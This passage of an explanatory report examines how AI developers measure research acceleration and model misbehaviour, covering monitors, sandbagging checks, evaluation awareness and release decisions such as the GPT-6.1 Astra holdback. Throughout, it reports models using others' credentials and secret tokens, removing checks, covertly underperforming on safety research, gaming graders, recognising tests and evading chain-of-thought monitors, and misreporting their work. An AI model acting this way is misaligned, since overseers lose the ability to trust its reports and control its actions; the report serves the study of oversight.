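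The slopes depend heavily on where the break falls. In a hypothetical example, a company's model A scores 120 at the start, B scores 132 after 12 months, C scores 138 after 18 months, D scores 144 after 24 months and E scores 153 after 27 months. For simplicity, the slopes below come from straight lines from A to the break and from the break to E.

| Break at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
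|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 12 | 16.8 | 1.4 |
| Model C | 12 | 20 | 1.7 |
| Model D | 12 | 36 | 3.0 |

The company's score jumped nine points in one three-month period. A late break date compares those three months with the earlier trend, while an early one spreads the jump over a longer period. The ratio for a late break is also much more sensitive to error. For a break at D, the ratio is 3.0, but it would fall to 1.7 if E's true score were 4 points lower and rise to 4.3 if the score were 4 points higher. Anthropic's intervals extend at least 4 points on either side of the score, although an error that shifts all the models' scores equally would not change the ratio.

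For Mythos Preview, Anthropic obtained ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the break date. It acknowledged that the trend included few models, that Mythos Preview's error bars were large, and that the faster pace might not last. It reported that the ratio was relatively stable when it removed groups of benchmarks or models. Anthropic also refitted the index as of each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. It gave no figures for this check, although they would help show how unusual Mythos Preview was.

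Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but denied that AI had doubled the pace. It gave four reasons.

Anthropic interviewed the people who did the work and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are sensitive. It shared some of those details with outside reviewers.

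Its second reason is that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects whatever help earlier models gave in building it, so it could not yet show what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors. This is a good reason not to attribute a faster pace to Mythos Preview, but it also means the ratio will lag behind any real acceleration.

The third is that research doesn't speed up as much as its staff do, because progress also depends on computing power for large experiments. Employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the speed of overall progress, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, those figures imply that a fourfold gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. This result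 depends heavily on the power, however. If progress grew with the square root of productivity, a fourfold gain would double its speed.

Anthropic also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution turned out to be real, but smaller than first reported or of a different kind. Some apparent discoveries came from the model reliably carrying out a human's plan. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

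In July, Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the ratio because it didn't count as a frontier model. Anthropic had left out Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for the same reason. Opus 5 had the highest score by 0.8 points, so a strict reading of the rule would have included it. But it came after Mythos 5 and scored only slightly higher, so including it would probably have lowered the ratio. Opus 5 scored above the old trend, unlike the two earlier Opus models, which were on it. Anthropic saw no sign of a further acceleration, though it called the evidence inconclusive. It also relied on other internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research, most of which it withheld for competitive reasons.

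The estimates changed again in the autumn. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems), Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. The second figure is lower than any of the April ratios, but this doesn't mean progress slowed, because a single jump has less effect on the ratio when new models lengthen the period after the break.

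### Which models count

Nine months after model E, the imaginary company releases model F, which scores 162. With the break still at D, the company has gained 18 points in a year, and the ratio has fallen from 3.0 to 1.5. But it gained only nine of those points in the nine months between E and F, which is its old pace of 12 a year, so the ratio is still above 1 only because of the jump from D to E.

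Suppose that in the same month the company finishes an unreleased model, G, which scores 168. Including G raises the gain since D to 24 points in a year and the ratio to 2.0. It also raises the pace after E to 20 points a year, so the company's pace seems to have increased permanently, whereas with only the released models the company seems to have made one jump and then returned to its earlier pace.

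thezvi describes the same disagreement about Anthropic. Judging by its public models alone, he considers it arguable that Mythos Preview was a one-off step and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. He thinks that the unreleased models rule this out. With them included, METR put the ratio at about 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports, and one of METR's researchers believes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold.

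A developer that adds unreleased models to the trend should also date every model in the same way. If the imaginary company usually releases a model two months after finishing it, G should be dated two months after its completion. The 24-point gain would then have taken 14 months, and the ratio would be 1.7 instead of 2.0. The earlier part of the trend should include unreleased models as well. Otherwise, the developer will be comparing its best internal models today with only the past models it chose to release.

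Even if the ratio is correct, it describes only one company's pace. thezvi notes that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's public index and has since drawn level, so part of its steeper trend may come from catching up. A company can improve faster by gaining money and computing power and copying what has worked elsewhere, without AI doing more of the research.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement on 5 November that the company would publish its own, fuller analysis in the coming weeks, covering the speed of progress inside Anthropic and where the company stood against its safety policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the statement.

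### The case for an index and the case against

The best argument for an index is that single tests become less informative as models improve. Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to show that its models were not yet dangerous, because a model that failed them was unlikely to speed up AI research much. By the time of Opus 5, its models had passed the highest human baseline on all but two of the tasks, and Anthropic no longer bases its decision on them. A developer can add harder tests to an index and still compare new scores with old ones, provided some models take both sets of tests. It can also score a model that has taken only some of the tests, though with wider error bars.

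A single number can't show that a model is good at some things and bad at others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. An index based mostly on coding tests would therefore favour Anthropic's models. A developer that writes its own tests for the work it cares about will tend to favour its own models in the same way, without meaning to. If it also trains its models for that work, the index will rise faster than their general ability.

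Capability indices are biased towards tasks that are easy to grade, because a benchmark needs a clear question and a reliable way to score the answer, and much research has neither. Employees told Anthropic in a survey that Mythos Preview's main weaknesses included managing vague, week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, research taste and checking its own work. Only one of the 18 respondents thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

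In one case from the same card, an employee asked the model to make a piece of code run faster. After improving the code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best. A colleague would have called this bad science, but an automatic grader that kept the fastest time would have rewarded it.

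METR attaches the same caveat to its own estimate. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to messier work. If so, the index could correctly measure how quickly models are improving at such tasks but overstate how quickly they are approaching being able to do the research themselves.

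## Scores for behaviour during training, and the bar for release

A capability index measures what a model can do, but not whether it will stay within its instructions or report honestly on its work. A model can get full marks on a coding test for fixing a bug even if it deleted someone's files. Developers therefore score behaviour too, usually as the rate at which a model does something it shouldn't. They call such behaviour misalignment, which means acting against what the developer or user intended.

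OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence: fixed sets of test tasks, observation of models in training and in use, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. The agents change a task, then adapt their next attempt to the model's response. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Such findings show that a failure is possible but not how common it is, because the agents went looking for it. OpenAI uses these findings to build fixed tests for comparing models.

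### Counting misbehaviour in a training run

During reinforcement learning, a model makes far more attempts at its tasks than people could read, so the developer has another AI model, called a monitor, check them for misbehaviour. A reward-hacking rate, for instance, is the share of attempts that the monitor flags as reward hacking. OpenAI tracks these flags throughout training and uses them to investigate the causes of a problem and to decide whether to continue, modify or pause the run.

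The measured rate of cheating depends on the monitor as well as the model. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 10,000 attempts. The monitor catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 9,900 honest attempts, or 99. The developer sees 179 flags, more than half of them false alarms. If the model's reasoning later becomes harder to interpret and the monitor catches only 40 of the 100, the number of flags falls to 139, so cheating appears to have dropped by 22 per cent even though the model cheats as often as before.

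When misbehaviour is very rare, nearly all the flags for it can be false. OpenAI's monitor grades severity from 0 to 4, where 4 means an action is part of a broader misaligned plan. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), level 4 has only appeared in false alarms and in artificial cases made to test the monitor.

A single serious event can lead a developer to stop a training run. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had designed the agent to work offline. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A slow rise in the flag rate is harder to act on, because the developer has to decide how large a rise is too large. OpenAI's account of how it measures alignment gives no figure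 for this.

### Grading transcripts from several checkpoints

Anthropic used a small sample to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, on tests of dangerous abilities. Sandbagging would make the model look safer than it was. The system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes the method.

Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from these tests. They came from the final model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained checkpoints. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave each transcript a sandbagging score, based on signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, and a general score for anything unusual or concerning. If the sandbagging score was above zero or the general score was at least 3 out of 10, a researcher reviewed the grader's response. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6.

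Developers can compare a model's scores with those of its partly trained checkpoints. If a model succeeded at a task halfway through training but fails at the end, it has either lost the skill or started to underperform deliberately. Anthropic examined the sharp drops in scores between checkpoints and found nothing worrying.

Even if a grader finds no sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts, the model may still sandbag at a low rate. If a model sandbags at a rate r, the chance of seeing no cases in n transcripts is (1 − r)^n. For 1,000 transcripts, this chance falls to 5 per cent when r is about 0.3 per cent, so a higher rate is unlikely. If only a quarter of the transcripts came from the final model, the same calculation would give a limit of 1.2 per cent for that model. Both limits assume that the grader misses nothing, but Anthropic warned that subtle sandbagging could easily go undetected if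 the model never mentioned it in its reasoning. thezvi thinks a better safeguard is to compare a model's dangerous skills with related harmless ones. For example, a model that was excellent at chemistry but oddly poor at one hazardous branch of it would deserve a closer look.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude models judge each other leniently. It told Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that a transcript came either from Claude or from a different model, and found that they favoured Claude only slightly. As thezvi points out, the test fails if Claude can recognise its own writing regardless of the label.

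### Replaying past work with a new model

Tests that a developer writes can look artificial, so OpenAI also has new models redo past tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, it took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, produce a new one. Another language model simulated the response to each command, and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the files to make the response more accurate. A monitor then graded the outcome.

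OpenAI focuses on severity 3, which covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or higher | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks with a flag at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks where the reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

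Astra received 53 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts are small, so the true reduction is uncertain. Treating the two counts as independent gives a rough 95 per cent interval of 30 to 69 per cent. A test of 400 tasks would have been too small to measure this difference, because even GPT-5.6 Sol received only about one serious flag in 740 tasks.

Astra did not improve in every respect. The monitor flagged it more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials. In one serious case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

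To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol the original and simulated versions of a task and asked it to pick the real one. It picked Astra's simulated version 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. That is fairly convincing, but GPT-5.6 Sol is older and less capable than Astra, which may detect signs of simulation that GPT-5.6 Sol misses.

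Keeping the earlier conversation fixed makes the comparison fair, but it also misses any trouble Astra would have caused in earlier turns. Because employees' work differs from customers' work, OpenAI treats the result mainly as a signal about risk inside the company.

A more serious doubt is that flags may have fallen partly because the monitor had less evidence. It used the model's written reasoning to identify misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. This matters most for subtle failures such as half-hearted work. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could recognise many severe kinds of misbehaviour, such as highly destructive actions, without seeing any reasoning.

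### Training against the measure

Once a developer can measure bad behaviour, it can train the model to score better on the measure, but this makes the measure less informative. Suppose a model cheats 100 times in 10,000 attempts, 80 of them in ways a monitor catches. The developer penalises every cheat the monitor catches, and training removes nine in ten of those, leaving 8. The 20 that the monitor misses are unaffected. The cheating the monitor catches has fallen by 90 per cent, but total cheating has fallen by 72 per cent, from 100 cases to 28. The monitor now catches about 29 per cent of cheats, down from 80 per cent. If the model also replaced some of the cheating that the monitor catches with cheating that it misses, the real improvement would be smaller.

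A faulty grader may also have taught Astra the wrong behaviour. After complaints that began in late August 2026, OpenAI investigated whether Astra was quietly underperforming on safety research. It gave the model matching coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on capabilities. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden checklist when the task was described as safety research and 16 per cent when it was described as capabilities work, according to results thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's monitors had flagged nothing in most of the sessions that prompted the complaints. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI also found a grader that scored covert refusals higher than open ones. OpenAI's engineers suspect that safety training accidentally rewarded the model for avoiding contentious work without admitting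 it.

Developers can protect a measure by keeping it out of training. OpenAI gives some information about how its behaviour tests for Astra relate to the model's training:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Relation to Astra's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% | OpenAI wrote the test after training |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% | OpenAI wrote the test after training |
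| Attacking a planted target outside the task | 55.4% | 0% | Training did not target this test but penalised cheating on other tasks |
| Causing unintended outcomes in workplace tasks, such as unauthorised payments | 18.8% | 3.4% | Training taught care with consequential actions |

The first two rows are the best evidence that Astra's good behaviour carries over to new situations, because those tests didn't exist until its training was over. The same tests will be weaker evidence for the next model if OpenAI uses these results to decide what to fix in it, because they will then have shaped its training even if it was never trained on them.

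A measure can also weaken when nobody trains against it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's written reasoning, but the model's ability to control that reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave differently from how it would in real use. This problem appeared in joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). They trained the model o3 to reason about a set of rules against scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. The rate at which o3 withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but OpenAI cautioned that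 the model's growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the results. In the same work, the rate at which a model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

Current models mention being evaluated more often. When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at the "xhigh" setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent. Apollo saw low rates of misbehaviour but concluded that they were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because of this awareness and because testing lasted only three days.

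A model that recognises when it is being tested could misbehave less in tests than in use, which would make its score misleading. If it recognises 41 per cent of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, its true rate of misbehaviour is 1.7 times the measured rate (1 / 0.59), assuming it is no better at recognising the tests most likely to elicit misbehaviour. That error is tolerable. But if the model recognises 95 per cent of its tests and mentions this in only some of them, the true rate could be 20 times the measured one.

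Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 had, but Anthropic's further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions. Anthropic's normal tests may therefore have made Opus 4.6 look slightly better behaved than it was.

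OpenAI tracks a broader behaviour it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI found that metagaming increased in o3 and newer models during some of the reinforcement learning meant to improve their capabilities. It appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. OpenAI reports that metagaming increased slightly over Astra's training, though this varied between sets of tasks.

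Metagaming does not always affect what a model does, so OpenAI separately counts the cases where it does so in a way that undermines the test. It calls these cases oversight gaming. For example, a model might leave a planted target alone only because it has worked out that the target is a trap. The model passes, but its pass is weak evidence of how it would treat a real target. OpenAI looks for such cases by having another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the written reasoning. It also tracks their rate during training, because a model may continue to reason this way but stop writing it down.

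In the replayed Codex tasks, OpenAI found almost the same rate of metagaming as in real use, which it takes as support for the simulation. But the rate of evaluation awareness was much higher, at 9.6 per cent for Astra against 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. Several different models had produced the originals, so the gap may reflect a difference between models rather than a flaw in the simulation. OpenAI also compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol after excluding every task where either model's reasoning showed awareness, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. Awareness that appeared in the models' reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's better result, but this check can't detect awareness that didn't appear there.

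Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how the trap in the planted-target test worked, yet it attacked the target in more than half of its runs. It may have assumed that nothing in the test was real. OpenAI found something similar in a recent study, where models that did a lot of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models. But the tests underestimated how often the models that metagamed a lot would respect warnings, and a pass mark depends on that rate.

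### Picking the best checkpoint

Choosing among checkpoints introduces another error, because a checkpoint can come top partly by luck. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good checkpoints, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best score will be too high by

1.54 × 2 ≈ 3.1 points

The 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. With two checkpoints it would be 0.56, making the best score about 1.1 points too high. With fifty it would be 2.25, making the best score about 4.5 points too high.

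Choosing the checkpoint with the best score can decide whether a model passes. Suppose each of ten checkpoints breaks a rule in 20 per cent of cases, and the developer tests each on its own set of 400 tasks, which gives a standard error of 2 percentage points. The developer will release a model only if it breaks the rule in 17 per cent of the tasks or fewer. Each checkpoint has about a 7 per cent chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one of the ten passes is about 50 per cent.

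The inflation is smaller if the checkpoints share some of their errors, as they do when they all take the same test. If three-quarters of the variance is shared, the unshared error has a standard deviation of 1 point, and picking the best of ten inflates its score by about 1.5 points. The inflation also shrinks if some checkpoints really are better than others, since the developer is then choosing partly on merit.

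A developer can avoid the problem by choosing the checkpoint with one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. It also makes sense to use new tasks for each round when a developer tests a model, fixes it and tests it again, because every round is another chance to pass by luck. To judge a published score, a reader would need to know how many versions the developer compared and whether the last test used new tasks.

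### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and Codex, where it would have handled complex tasks with less human help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it also fell short in how it told users about its work. In tests, the model carried on without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI found it more deceptive than its predecessor.

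Jain described the decision as a trade-off. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to what the company calls laziness, a tendency to make less effort when a task gets difficult. But a model that keeps looking for ways to finish a task is also more likely to try something the user hasn't allowed.

OpenAI planned to look for the root cause and to use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It intended to keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6.

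OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

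OpenAI did not publish the tests behind the decision, the model's scores or the bar for release, so outsiders can't tell whether the model missed narrowly, as "didn't quite" suggests, or by a wide margin. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds don't help, because they concern a model's abilities, while Jain was describing its behaviour. The September system card for GPT-6 Astra includes tests for the same kinds of failure, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have done badly on those, but this is a guess.

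Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The missing figures strengthen his case, because if OpenAI had released the model, outsiders would have had no published bar to hold it to. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

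### What OpenAI accepted in GPT-6.2

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released two new models, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The overview of their system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. Jain had criticised GPT-6.1 Astra for a similar kind of failure.

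| Model | Decision | Staying within its authorisation | Reporting on its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Released from 3 September | Worked around warnings in 19% of runs, against 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Misrepresented coding work about a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Held back on 28 September | Below the bar | Below the bar, and more deceptive than its predecessor |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released on 17 November | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles |

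The overview gives no pass mark for omitted obstacles, and neither does *How we measure alignment*, which lists them among the failures that OpenAI tests for. It is therefore unclear why one model passed and the other didn't. GPT-6.2 Astra may have misled users less often than GPT-6.1 Astra, or OpenAI may have decided that staying within scope mattered more. OpenAI may also have changed the bar. If it published both models' omission rates, readers could infer that the bar lay between them, assuming that the bar stayed the same and that omissions decided the outcome.

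thezvi takes even the "similar" scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. When a model recognises more of its tests, the same score is weaker evidence that it will behave well in real use.

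OpenAI says its decisions draw on much more than fixed tests, including observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing. It adds that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next. This is a good reason not to let any single score decide a release. But OpenAI could still set a minimum score for each test in advance and publish it, while remaining free to hold back a model that met every minimum.

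## What developers' published reports leave out, and what the law requires

A developer usually publishes two documents with a new model. The launch announcement, written for customers and the press, presents selected benchmark scores. The system card, which some companies call a model card, is longer and covers safety tests as well as abilities. Developers normally publish these documents only when they release a model, which helps explain why outsiders know so little about the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Reports on released models also have large gaps, which several research teams have tried to measure.

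### Which scores reach the announcement

For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026), Baack, Buschek and Bohacek recorded by hand every benchmark in the launch announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63 per cent) appeared in only one developer's announcements and 89 appeared in only one release.

To rank the benchmarks by popularity, they used

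√(number of developers × number of releases)

so that a company with many releases couldn't push its favourite test to the top on its own. A benchmark that one developer cites in 30 releases gets 5.5, while one that six developers cite in a total of 10 releases gets 7.7. AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, came first, but even this appeared in only 47 per cent of the announcements. The tenth most cited benchmark appeared in about 25 per cent and the fifteenth in 16 per cent. Someone choosing between two companies' models will therefore often find few scores in common.

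The figures probably overstate the problem for anyone comparing chatbots, because the sample includes models that generate images, audio or video, and mathematics tests don't apply to a video generator. Developers also drop benchmarks that have become too easy. Some of the fragmentation would therefore remain even if every developer chose its tests in good faith.

The way developers label the tests is harder to excuse. LiveCodeBench measures programming ability, but only 54 per cent of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". A reader who sees a high score under "reasoning" may credit the model with a general ability when the developer tested only its programming. LiveCodeBench clearly belongs under coding, though the categories of borderline benchmarks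 are open to dispute, because one researcher assigned them and the others reviewed the choices.

Developers also continue to cite benchmarks with known faults. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark with the faulty oganesson question. It found that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29 per cent of these questions. More than 60 per cent of the year's mentions of the benchmark came after FutureHouse published its review.

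Some developers write the tests they cite. In the sample, 36 benchmarks came wholly or partly from a developer that used them on its own models, and OpenAI alone had created 10 of the benchmarks it highlighted. Baack and colleagues think this practice is growing, because 53 per cent of the 36 dated from 2025, compared with 28 per cent of all the benchmarks. That is weak evidence of a trend, because a developer can cite its own benchmark as soon as it is finished, while an outside benchmark needs time to gain users. The developers' own tests would therefore look newer in any year.

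None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety. The study left out system cards, where developers usually report safety tests, so this finding concerns what they advertise, not what they measure. At least one later announcement, OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra*, did include a safety result. It reported that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. The system card gives a higher figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, possibly from the same test under different conditions.

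Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements work less as measuring tools than as "flexible narrative devices". Their counts show that the published selection of benchmarks is a poor basis for comparing models, but can't establish that developers chose benchmarks to fit a narrative, since only the developers know their reasons.

### Missing test conditions

System cards give more detail. STREAM, a checklist that researchers drew up in 2025 after consulting governments, academics and AI companies, has 28 criteria for what system cards should report about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. These include how many questions a test has, which version of the model took it, who graded the answers, how human experts score and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

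Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers independently marked each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, but only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. All three then settled disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment. All three had also helped to write STREAM, the checklist they were applying.

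Documentation varied widely between reports and between tests in the same report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, so the industry as a whole probably did worse.

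The companies could have improved their reports a good deal by copying each other. Of 23 criteria, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. Google DeepMind was the only company to give confidence intervals for a virology test, but it left out the human experts' scores that the other two included. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was possibly level with them on the rest. The original chart compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how worrying its abilities were. The added comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

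The same virology test shows how much a test's format can matter. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent when asked to pick a single correct answer to each question. The test's creators later recommended a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and on this o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. The easier format may have hidden a real gain in troubleshooting laboratory work, a dangerous ability. OpenAI named the format it used and couldn't have known about the later recommendation, but readers of its report had no way to tell that the choice mattered.

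All three reports missed the same seven criteria. None gave an example question or fully described how testers tried to get the best performance out of the model. None explained what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion about the risk. Anthropic came closest on this last point because it published a threshold for each test, but it didn't explain how it would combine the results into an overall conclusion.

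Example questions matter most for private tests. Anthropic used a 33-question benchmark on biological weapons that outsiders couldn't look up, so readers couldn't tell whether it required the model to recall facts or to plan. They could still estimate the error from the number of questions. At a score of 80 per cent, the standard error is about 7 percentage points.

Three reports on one kind of risk are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined far more results in less depth. They collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and used software to check whether each came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test.

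For every test, these settings included the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum output length. For tests of AI agents, the software also checked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule in the results, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one of the settings. The plan and the limits were missing from every agent test. This omission is serious because a longer time limit alone can raise an agent's score.

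Developers gave less detail than outsiders did. In 180 cases where both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the developers' reports contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6 per cent of them on average.

However, a setting that is missing from the database may still be in the developer's report. Some of the results came from automatic converters and copies of leaderboards, which can lose details that the developer put in a footnote. Missing information affects another of the paper's main findings even more. Ghosh and colleagues report that the median benchmark had only 10.7 per cent of the recommended documentation, or three of 28 fields. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the database that supplied much of this information. The median benchmark therefore had no such description, and its low score may partly reflect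 existing documents that the software hadn't processed.

The third main finding, that hardly anyone checks anyone else's results, is probably more robust. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 181 cases several organisations had reported on the same measure, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the paper's 5 per cent threshold. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of these gaps may be chance, especially on small benchmarks. Others may come from differences in the tests themselves. For instance, a score of 99.4 per cent for GPT-5 on "MATH" refers to the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. Without the test conditions, a reader can't tell whether the organisations disagree about the model or measured different things.

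### The changing results for GPT-6 Astra

Developers sometimes change the figures in a report after publishing it, so even a complete set of test conditions would describe only one version. OpenAI published the launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern Time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon. In a report for Fortune, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared copies saved by the Internet Archive and found that five metrics had changed by the time the post returned. Some changed again the next day.

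| Test | Model | First version, 3 September | Republished version, 3 September | Evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
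| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, OpenAI's internal version | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

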